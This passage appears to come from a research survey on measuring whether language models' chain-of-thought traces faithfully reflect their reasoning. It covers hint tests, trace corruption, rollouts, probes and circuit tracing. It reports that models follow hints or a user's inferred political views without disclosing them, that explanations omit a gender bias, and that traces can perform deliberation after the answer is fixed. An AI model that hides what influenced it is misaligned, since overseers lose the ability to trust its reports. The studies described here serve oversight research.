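The judge turned out to matter a great deal. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A keyword search passed 74.4% of them. Sending the traces without a keyword match to a panel of three language models raised the figure to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 on its own passed 69.7%. The gap between the panel method and Sonnet depended heavily on the type of hint:

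| Hint | Keywords, then a panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An expert favours this option | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model chose this option before | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata gives this answer | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The grading program expects this answer | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 88.4 | 79.4 |

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose a trace mentions that the professor suggested B, introduces a careful analysis of the chemistry, and also arrives at B. A keyword search passes the trace because it mentions the professor. Sonnet was supposed to pass a trace only if the trace's argument depended on the hint, so it fails this one. For the hints about an expert, the panel method passed 883 traces that Sonnet failed, and Sonnet passed two that the panel method failed.

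The choice between the panel method and Sonnet can also reverse the order of two models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Young considers both readings defensible, but they suit different purposes. A person who monitors a model for improper influence may need only a mention, because it tells them where to look. The stricter standard is better for someone who wants to know why the model chose B. The trace is in the sample because the model chose B only when the prompt mentioned the professor. Unless the model switched by chance, the trace gives the wrong reason for the answer, even though it mentions the right one in passing. Sonnet's verdicts may also be unreliable. It counted the phrase "expected format" as a reference to hidden metadata, and the study has no human labels to check such decisions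 against.

### Thirty models, with right and wrong hints

Anthropic reported that some newer models rarely used hints, which left the test with little to measure. In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had an automated research system repeat Chen and colleagues' test on thirty models, with people designing the experiments. Every model still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. The type of hint mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever adopted a user's wrong opinion, but it often followed code that seemed to leak the grader's answer. An evaluator who used only user opinions as hints could easily conclude that the model ignores hints.

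The results for DeepSeek-R1 did not replicate. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues reported, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged its traces much more faithful. When Claude 3 Opus, an older model, judged the same traces, the score came close to the published one. The choice of judge could therefore explain the higher faithfulness score, but not why R1 followed hints less often, since that is measured from its answers alone. The 39% is best read as the result of one experiment rather than a fixed property of R1.

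All thirty models scored higher on faithfulness when the hint was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) found a larger gap on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged strong harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

One explanation is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to address it in the trace, while a correct hint does not. Another is that the model sometimes solves the problem without using the hint. An evaluator can use a correct hint only on a question that the model got wrong the first time, but the model may get it right on a second attempt without help. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the GPQA questions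 twice without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time.

Chen and colleagues' correction doesn't solve this problem, because second attempts favour the correct option instead of being spread evenly across all the options. Suppose a model missed 100 four-option questions. When given correct hints, it switches to the right answer on 60 of them and to another wrong answer on 10. The formula counts only 5 of the 60 switches as chance and gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.92. But if the model would have solved 30 of the 60 on a second attempt without the hint, $\alpha$ should be 0.5. A model that mentioned the hint in all 30 cases where it mattered would score about 0.55 instead of 1.

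The thirty-model replication checked how much this matters by asking the missed questions several more times without hints and dropping those the model got right at least once, about 41% of them. The median gap between wrong and correct hints then fell from 34 to 19 points but remained in every model. This result rests on few questions, because strong models miss few. For most of the Claude models, only 14 to 63 MMLU questions were suitable for correct hints.

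Models probably do use some of the correct hints that their traces don't mention. Cornish and Rogers found that R1 rechecked its answer significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so the hint changed how R1 reasoned even though the trace seldom mentioned it. Wrong hints are still safer for measuring faithfulness, because a model is unlikely to reach a particular wrong answer on its own.

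### What the public answer leaves out

Many users see only the answer and the short explanation that comes with it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the private traces and public answers separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4 |
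| Trace only | 55.4 |
| Answer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

GPT-OSS-120B's traces contained the keywords 93% of the time, and its answers never did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the keywords appeared only in the trace in 19.6% of cases. An evaluator who reads only the answers would therefore miss the keywords much more often for some models than for others.

The figures for traces are probably too high. The keywords include "consistent", "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which can all appear in ordinary reasoning about a science question. A trace is also usually much longer than an answer, so it is more likely to contain a keyword by accident. Accidental matches can't easily explain a gap as large as the one for GPT-OSS-120B, but they do make the 55.4% average approximate.

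Tests of closed models have a similar problem. In the thirty-model replication, the newest GPT-5.6 models followed many wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but the judge could read only summaries of their traces, and the summaries may have left out mentions of the hints.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

A hint in an exam question is artificial. A model that works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, also reads emails, notes and search results that may reveal what the user would like to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, built FACE-Eval to test such cases. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives a cue to the user's political views. The cue appears in either the user's message or a tool result, and it either states the preference or leaves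 the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

A mention of the cue is not enough to pass. The trace must state an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. If a share $f$ of the answers match the preference and a share $d$ of those have a trace that states this intention, the share of undisclosed matches is

$$f(1-d)$$

The distinction matters because a low $d$ does little harm if $f$ is also low. If a model matches the preference in 60% of its answers and discloses this in half of those cases, 30% of its answers are undisclosed matches. If it matches the preference in 20% of its answers and discloses this in a tenth of those cases, 18% are undisclosed matches.

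All 15 open-weight models disclosed the cue less often when it came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. Undisclosed matches were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results than with user messages. Telling the models to state where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer narrowed this gap in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, undisclosed matches became more common for cues in user messages, so a narrower gap did not always mean better disclosure.

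Some of the gap may come from coincidence. Each cue has two versions that favour opposite sides, so a model that ignored it and always took the same side would match it half the time. Across the four combinations of source and directness, answers matched the cue between 43% and 58% of the time. Gema and colleagues tried to limit coincidences by keeping only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without a cue, but this does not exclude every coincidence. A model that matches a cue by coincidence has nothing to disclose. If tool results influence models less than user messages do, coincidences will make up more of the matches for tool results and lower the measured rate of disclosure. OLMo-3.1-32B fits this pattern because it had the largest disclosure gap and its answers seldom matched cues from tools.

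The team also tested whether another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could spot tailored answers by scoring each response. It scored a tailored response above an untailored one about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the trace as well as the answer raised this rate by one or two percentage points for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

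### How much an omission matters

METR mainly objects that the hints in these tests are too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything about it in the trace. If a hint takes several steps to follow, the model may have to write them out, and a reader can then find them.

METR tested this with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model had failed ten times out of ten. It then added clues of varying difficulty. A simple clue gave the answer directly, while a harder one might give it as the length of a sentence plus 4,002. To measure whether a model needed its trace to work out a clue, METR asked it to solve the clue without any working.

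It also used two definitions of faithfulness. Under the strict one, the trace has to acknowledge the clue. Under the relaxed one, it can instead show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2 and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace fails the strict definition because it invents a source, but passes the relaxed one because it shows every major step.

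The traces were unreliable under the strict definition, even for hard clues, but under the relaxed one they almost never failed when the model needed its trace to work out the clue. Among 21,272 such traces, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid both the clue and the working. Dhoot and colleagues found a similar pattern in eleven newer models. All eleven followed simple hints, often without mentioning them, but most followed complex hints without disclosing them at close to the rate expected with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints and disclosed nearly all of them in its traces. In other cases, a model may have been unable to work out the hint, and the experiment can't distinguish this from reluctance to use it.

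METR then tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It detected the use of simple clues about as well, even though the traces that used them were often unfaithful. A trace that jumps to the answer of a very hard problem looks suspicious whether or not it mentions a clue.

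That is good evidence that an unfaithful trace can still be informative, but detection was easier here than it would be in practice. METR's prompt pushed the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them, and this sometimes made the traces look odd. The traces with and without clues also came from different problems. False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. If 10 traces in 1,000 used a clue, a detector with these error rates would flag nearly all 10, along with about 38 that didn't use one.

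Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a trace "unfaithful" because it omits the hint. They call it incomplete, since a trace compresses a computation spread across a network into a line of text and always leaves something out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. A trace cannot include everything, but a reader who wants to understand why the model chose its answer needs to know about a hint that changed it.

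The hint test also covers only the causes that an evaluator thinks to plant. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between a 26-year-old woman and a 54-year-old man for a nursing job. It picked the woman 74% of the time. When the experimenters swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

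Luo and colleagues fix this by changing the answer instead of the explanation. Their program deletes from the question everything the explanation did not cite as a reason for the answer, then asks the model again. An unmentioned hint can no longer affect the answer, so the model gets a perfect score on the hint test, provided the program correctly identifies what the explanation cited. By contrast, telling Qwen3.5-9B to ignore the user's opinion lowered its score from 0.225 to 0.019. When the model followed a hint despite this instruction, it almost never mentioned the hint.

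Neither the program nor the hint test addresses the opposite fault, which is citing a reason that had no effect on the answer. A trace can mention the hint and also include calculations that played no part in the answer. To find those calculations, an evaluator has to delete or corrupt the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

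## Testing whether the written steps affect the answer

Suppose a model solves the bakery problem with the three good steps and answers 30. An evaluator can change the second step from 36 − 10 = 26 to 36 − 10 = 24 and have the model answer again. If it now answers 28, it used the number in the trace. If it still answers 30, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Much of the work on such tests has tried to distinguish between these explanations.

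### Four ways of editing a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four kinds of edit:

| Edit | If it has an effect | If it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and ask for the answer | The missing sentences contributed to the answer | The model had its answer by then, or could find it without the rest |
| Replace one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue | The model followed the text, whether or not the original sentence was sound | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
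| Reword the start of the trace and let the model continue | The exact wording may carry hidden information, or the paraphrase lost some of the meaning | Wording alone does not explain the benefit of the trace |
| Replace the trace with rows of dots | If accuracy beats that of no trace, extra computation helps by itself | The benefit depends on what the trace contains |

They tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model from Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces were short, averaging four sentences. For the first two edits, they scored each set of questions by roughly the average share of answers that differed from the original, over all the places where they cut or altered the trace:

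| Questions | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy gained by writing a trace (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

A trace can influence the answer without improving it. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

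In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. A mistake inserted into the written reasoning changed 24% to 20%. Although the question still gave 24%, the model used 20% and got 6%, which was not an option, and then chose 4.67%.

Rows of dots did not raise accuracy on any set, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' earlier result, and paraphrasing made almost no difference. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, whose difficulty Lanham and colleagues could control, the models relied on the trace less when the sums were easier. These findings describe models from 2023 that had not been trained to write long traces, but later studies have examined the effect of difficulty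 again.

Zaman and Srivastava use a stricter version of the filler test. They replace the whole trace with a single "..." and count the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Like Mehta's score, this penalises a model that can reach the same answer without its trace.

### Errors that spread and errors that disappear

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested directly whether steps matter more on hard problems. They took traces that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy in parentheses. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

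| Questions | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 (86.5) | 12.4 (55.3) | 5.1 (38.5) |
| MMLU | 22.3 (74.8) | 62.8 (40.8) | 2.7 (52.4) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9 (57.9) | 65.5 (40.1) | 16.8 (20.2) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more often on the sets the model found harder. A model at the limit of its ability has few other ways to solve a problem, so it is less able to recover from a bad step.

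The kind of error could also explain the pattern, because the GSM8K errors were wrong numbers or operations and the others were false statements in words. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements about GSM8K problems spread only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard spread 64.5% of the time. In their statistical model, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. But the kind of error can matter more within a task than those percentages suggest. On the same hard arithmetic task, false statements in words spread only 18.6% of the time, probably because they didn't change the numbers in the calculation.

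Some of the errors on MMLU may have spread without much inference by the model. A model can't work out a fact it doesn't know, so it may accept what the text asserts, much as it would accept a hint. Some of the inserted steps confidently asserted a wrong option, such as a claim that the answer was clearly the Golgi apparatus. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts". The hard arithmetic is better evidence that a model depends on its own intermediate results.

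Automatic scoring also exaggerated the differences. Two people checked a random sample and found that errors spread in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the ranking of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

The DeepSeek model, which learned from the traces of a larger reasoning model, is an exception, as few errors spread even on sets where its accuracy was low. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training gave it a habit of checking its work. This is plausible, but their data can't reliably distinguish checking the step from ignoring it. The share of recovered Gemma traces labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the judge's instructions.

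### The same model with opposite results

Gemma almost always recovered from errors on GSM8K, which suggests that its written steps hardly affect its answers there. But *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the same dataset and found that its answers depended strongly on the steps.

Their measure, normalised logit difference decay, uses confidence instead of the final answer. A logit is the score that a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. Let $m$ be the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. The measure compares this margin after the original trace with the margin after a trace that stops at a corrupted step:

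$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the corruption lowers the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75, although the correct answer is still the most likely one. A fall to −1 gives 125, and a rise to 5 gives −25. (The paper also divides both margins by the typical spread of the model's logits, to make models comparable. Since the same number divides the top and bottom of the fraction, it cancels out.)

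On GSM8K, Gemma scored 61.5, and Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored about 96. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the tests measure at different points. After the incorrect step "36 − 10 = 24", a model that must answer immediately has only the 24 to use, while a model that may continue can return to the question, recalculate 26 and finish with 30. A model's confidence can also fall sharply without changing its answer.

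Whether the model continues after an error or has to answer immediately may explain another disagreement. Jia and Mu found that errors a quarter of the way through a trace spread in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. Ye and colleagues found the greatest influence late in the trace, usually 70% to 85% of the way through, though for two models on one task it came at the last step. If the model continues, an early error has more later steps to affect, but if it has to answer immediately, a late error is more damaging because it affects a result close to the answer.

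The three models differed most on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented categories such as wumpuses. All three answered at least 99% of the problems correctly, but DeepSeek-Coder scored 84.3 for dependence on the trace, Llama 20.6 and Gemma −52.5. Corrupting Gemma's traces made it more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma already has its answer and that the trace only interferes. But their test also removes every step after the corrupted one, so the shorter text could have raised Gemma's confidence. A test that corrupted one step and kept the later ones would help separate the two effects.

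### When the answer stops changing

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the cutting test to newer reasoning models. They forced the model to answer before any reasoning, then again with the trace cut off after each sentence.

Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries overall, but the rate varied widely by task. Excluding changes that lasted only a few sentences, the answer changed in 77% of mathematics problems, 37% of searches, where the answer was the query to send, and 33% of multiple-choice questions. The model's choice of tool changed in 1% of cases. On harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and problems from the 2026 AIME, between 32% and 67% of the tokens came after the last change.

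This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. A forced answer may be a guess, and on a question with four options, a random guess will match the eventual answer a quarter of the time. The text after the last change may also include checks that confirmed the answer. Such checks are still useful because, like adding up a bill a second time, they could have exposed a mistake.

### Step importance from rollouts

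Editing a trace gives a model text that it might never have written. If the answer then changes, the unfamiliar text may be part of the reason, especially when dots replace a whole argument. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving the trace intact and sampling new continuations from each point in it.

Let $s_t$ be the question together with all the steps before step $a_t$. Let $V(s_t)$ be the probability that a continuation from there ends in the same final answer as the original trace. The importance of the step is the change it makes to that probability:

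$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_t \text{ followed by } a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Du and colleagues call this the step's self-advantage. Unlike an advantage in GRPO, it can differ from step to step. If a trace ends in a wrong answer, a step towards that answer scores positively. A second version uses the probability of reaching the correct answer instead.

They estimate each probability from 50 rollouts. In a long trace on a competition geometry problem, the model twice suspected that it had made an error. At step 220 it considered checking how it had set up the problem, and at step 305 it considered whether it had the wrong coordinates for point A. The first check left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, so its importance was 0. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, equivalent to going from 26 of 50 rollouts to 47:

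$$A = 0.94 - 0.52 = 0.42$$

The two sentences look much alike, and a reader would have little reason to treat the second as the turning point.

A step counts as consequential if it changes the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction. Comparing the estimates just before and after a step would not be enough, because the estimates are too noisy. When the true probability is 0.5, the difference between two estimates from 50 rollouts each has a standard error of 0.1. About a third of steps with no effect would therefore seem to change the probability by 0.1 or more, which could produce many false positives in a trace with hundreds of steps.

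Du and colleagues instead assume that the probability stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. An algorithm finds the likely jumps and pools the rollouts on each side. With 25 steps on each side of a jump, each pool has 1,250 rollouts, which cuts the standard error of the comparison to about 0.02. They label a step consequential only if there is at least a 95% probability that the true change exceeds 0.1 and the jump can be located at that single step from the data.

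To check the labels, the rollouts were split in half. Between 97% and 99% of the consequential steps found in one half also passed in the other, compared with 10% to 36% when each step was tested separately. The method does worse when confidence builds gradually. In simulations where the probability rose steadily over five steps, it credited the change to a single step 81% of the time. Such climbs appeared in at most 13% of real traces.

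Consequential steps were rare. For Qwen3-1.7B, they made up about 2% of steps with thinking mode off and 0.5% with it on. Traces for hard AIME problems almost always had at least one consequential step, while traces for GSM8K problems often had none, which fits the earlier evidence about difficulty.

### Necessary steps that score zero

A step can be essential and still have almost no importance by this measure. Suppose the bakery model writes 36 − 10 = 26 in 98% of its attempts. With that step, it reaches 30 with probability 0.95, and with any other step in its place, the probability is only 0.10. Before the step, the probability is

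$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.933$$

so the step's importance is 0.95 − 0.933 = 0.017, far below the threshold. The rollouts before the step nearly all go on to include it, so its benefit is already in the starting probability.

Du and colleagues recognise this and prove a formula for comparing a step with its alternatives. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes the step, the difference is

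$$\frac{A}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.017}{1-0.98} = 0.85$$

They did not use this version in their experiments because it requires deciding whether two differently worded steps are the same. The measure they did use therefore finds steps where a trace could have gone differently, but it can miss steps the argument needs.

This affects how to read one of Du and colleagues' main results. They call a step's probability of success high if at least 32 of 50 rollouts succeed. With thinking mode on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's traces had a high probability of success at every step, including the first, compared with 24% with it off. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

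A high probability of success from the first step doesn't show that the model knew the answer in advance, because every rollout from the start includes a full trace of its own. A model that can't do a sum in its head but always gets it right on paper would also have a high probability from the first step. The rise from 24% to 61% therefore shows only that thinking made success more dependable. The team also left out thinking traces of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total. Those probably included many of the hardest problems, so the 61% may be too high.

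The measure gives a clearer result when the question contains a hint. Du and colleagues asked the same model whether the writers of 100 personal anecdotes were in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces had at least one consequential step. When the question mentioned that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% of traces had one, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. The hint usually determined the verdict before the model began to weigh the arguments.

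### Predicting importance from the text

If readers could recognise the important steps, they would not need thousands of rollouts to find them. Du and colleagues gave LLM judges the question, the correct answer and the full response, and asked them to rate each step's effect. The researchers then scored how well the ratings placed consequential steps at the top. A random order would score about 0.02, and because the labels are noisy, even a very good predictor would reach only about 0.6.

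The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on problems from the main datasets. Critics, which are models trained on the rollout results to predict the effect of each step, scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with wrong answers but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with correct answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong-answer traces, compared with 8% to 16% in correct-answer traces.

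Some of the success on wrong answers may be because the consequential step in those traces was often the one that announced the final answer, which any reader can spot. The turning points that lead to a correct answer are harder to find. Process reward models trained on rollout labels face a similar problem, since they have to predict from the text how a step changes the model's chances of answering correctly.

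### Routes from the question to the answer

Instead of scoring single steps, an evaluator can ask how much of the answer passes through the trace at all. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three requirements, where $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer:

| Requirement | Meaning | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The trace determines the answer | Another model's uncertainty about the answer when it sees only the trace, $H(A \mid C)$ |
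| Completeness | Given the trace, the prompt adds nothing about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$ | How much the answer's probabilities change when the model can't look back at the prompt |
| Necessity | Changing the trace changes the answer | How much those probabilities change when the model can't look back at the trace |

Researchers also measure sensitivity with gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer. If the answer is much more sensitive to the trace's tokens than to the prompt's, it probably depends mainly on the trace.

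Jia and colleagues tested the measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so the measures were expected to rank Qwen as more faithful. The sufficiency and gradient measures did, but the necessity measure, which blocks access to the trace, ranked DeepSeek as more faithful. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure of necessity is unreliable.

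The metric may have correctly measured something else. A model that openly follows a hint can read the answer from the prompt, so removing the trace might change its answer very little, no matter how honest the trace was. Comparing only two models is also a weak test, since a metric that ranked them at random would get the order right half the time.

A larger problem is that a trace can pass on information while misreporting where it came from. The hint-driven argument that fish cause cancer could be an example. If the model took its answer from the end of that argument, the trace determined the answer, the prompt added nothing once the trace was known, and changing the trace would probably have changed the answer. The trace would then meet all three requirements even though it never mentions the hint.

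### Influence without validity

None of these measures shows whether a step is true or follows from the others. False steps can determine the answer, as the corruption experiments show. An evaluator who kept only the influential steps could therefore keep the mistake that ruined one trace and discard a sound check that confirmed the answer in another.

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberate errors to examine the links between steps instead. The method cuts a trace at several points and has a model write a faulty continuation from each. In one example, the original continuation uses sin *D* = 0.7 and an opposite side of 7 to find that a right triangle's hypotenuse is 10, then calculates the remaining side as √51. The faulty continuation uses the remaining side in place of the hypotenuse in the sine formula, so it gets 10 for that side. A model then chooses between the two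 continuations. If it chooses the original in five of six comparisons, the trace scores 0.83 for its links. The method multiplies this by a score for how confidently a model judges that the trace leads to the correct answer. With a confidence of 0.9, the overall score would be 0.75.

Both continuations come from a language model and share the same opening, which should reduce a judge's tendency to favour its own style. But the original can be better than a broken argument and still be invalid. For example, a judge could prefer the survey trace that wrongly added 80 and 60 to get 140 over a version that also added them but got the sum wrong.

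Repetition can also hide a step's influence. If the 26 appears twice in a trace, deleting either copy may leave the answer at 30, because the model can read the other. An evaluator who tests one sentence at a time would conclude that neither matters, so it helps to remove both together. Even then, the model might still answer 30 by recalculating the 26 from the question without writing it down. Editing the text can't show whether the model also did that calculation internally when the trace was intact.

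## Comparing the trace with the model's internal activations

To find out whether a model calculated the 26 internally, an evaluator has to examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for each token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record them, but it is hard to work out what they represent and whether the model uses them in the way the trace describes.

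### Training a probe to predict the answer

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict one piece of information from a model's activations. To build one that predicts the model's answers, a researcher has the model solve many multiple-choice questions, records the activations along each trace and labels them with the option the model chose, whether or not it was correct. The probe learns to predict that option from the activations up to a random point in the trace. On a new trace, it gives a probability for each option at every token.

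Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained such probes on the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-OSS-120B. Their probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, if $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe calculates

$$z = \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(Wz)$$

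Training sets $q$, which gives more weight to informative tokens, and $W$, which turns the average into a score for each option. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. On new MMLU questions, the probe for R1 predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace, compared with 32% for a probe that read one token at a time.

A probe could in principle solve the questions itself instead of reading an answer the model has already reached. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a copy of the probe on random labels, and the copy scored 28%, about the level of chance. But even a powerful probe could not learn the task from random labels. The probe's simplicity is a better reason to think that the model does most of the computation needed to answer the questions.

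The team compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the answer from part of a trace. In the first, they cut the trace short and forced R1 or GPT-OSS to answer, as Lanham and colleagues did. In the second, they showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the partial trace and asked which option the model was heading for. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. If the probe can predict the answer long before Gemini can, the activations contain information that is not yet evident in the trace.

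### Early answers on easy questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers usually matched the model's final choice from the start of the trace, while Gemini could not identify it until later. For one question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA, which has much harder questions, all three methods predicted the final choice poorly at first and improved gradually.

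Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative if the model keeps writing as though it were deliberating after its activations already indicate a confident answer. To measure this, they compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference in these rates near zero means that the answer became readable from the text about as quickly as it did by the other method.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with text reader | Forced answer compared with text reader |
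|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is striking for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS, whose difference on GPQA was still about half its difference on MMLU. Part of the gap on MMLU arises because Gemini was told to reply "N/A" when unsure, whereas the probe always picked an option. A reader who was allowed to solve the easy questions could probably have predicted many of the final answers without looking at the trace. The gap therefore measures only what can be learned from the trace, which is narrower than what an outsider could predict.

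The team also looked for moments when the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. The paper's abstract states that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but the detailed results support a weaker claim. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, R1's probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it. Those traces had about 20 such moments per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the rest. For GPT-OSS the figures were 53 and 96. An expression of doubt is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but models also write "wait" when the probe's confidence stays high throughout.

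The results on timing were even less clear. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as in other ten-step stretches. This did not hold on GPQA, and the results changed substantially with the number of steps in the window and the definition of a jump.

An accurate probe can also save computation. If R1 stopped as soon as the probe was 95% confident on MMLU, and the probe's prediction became the answer, accuracy stayed at 97% of its original level and R1 wrote 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% confidence gave the same relative accuracy and saved 50%. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA.)

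### Tracing a calculation through the network

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to recover the intermediate steps by which a model reached its answer, which a probe for the final answer does not show. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a replacement for part of the network, made of 30 million features that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others on the way to the output. Because this trace describes the replacement, they checked it by suppressing the same features in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as predicted.

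When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude wrote that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This explanation is a valid argument for 95, but it doesn't describe the calculation Claude performed.

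However, Claude wrote this explanation after it had answered, in reply to a second question. The example shows that a model can describe a textbook method it did not use. If Claude had written the same steps before answering, they might have affected the answer, because Claude could have read the 15 and the carried 1 from its own text.

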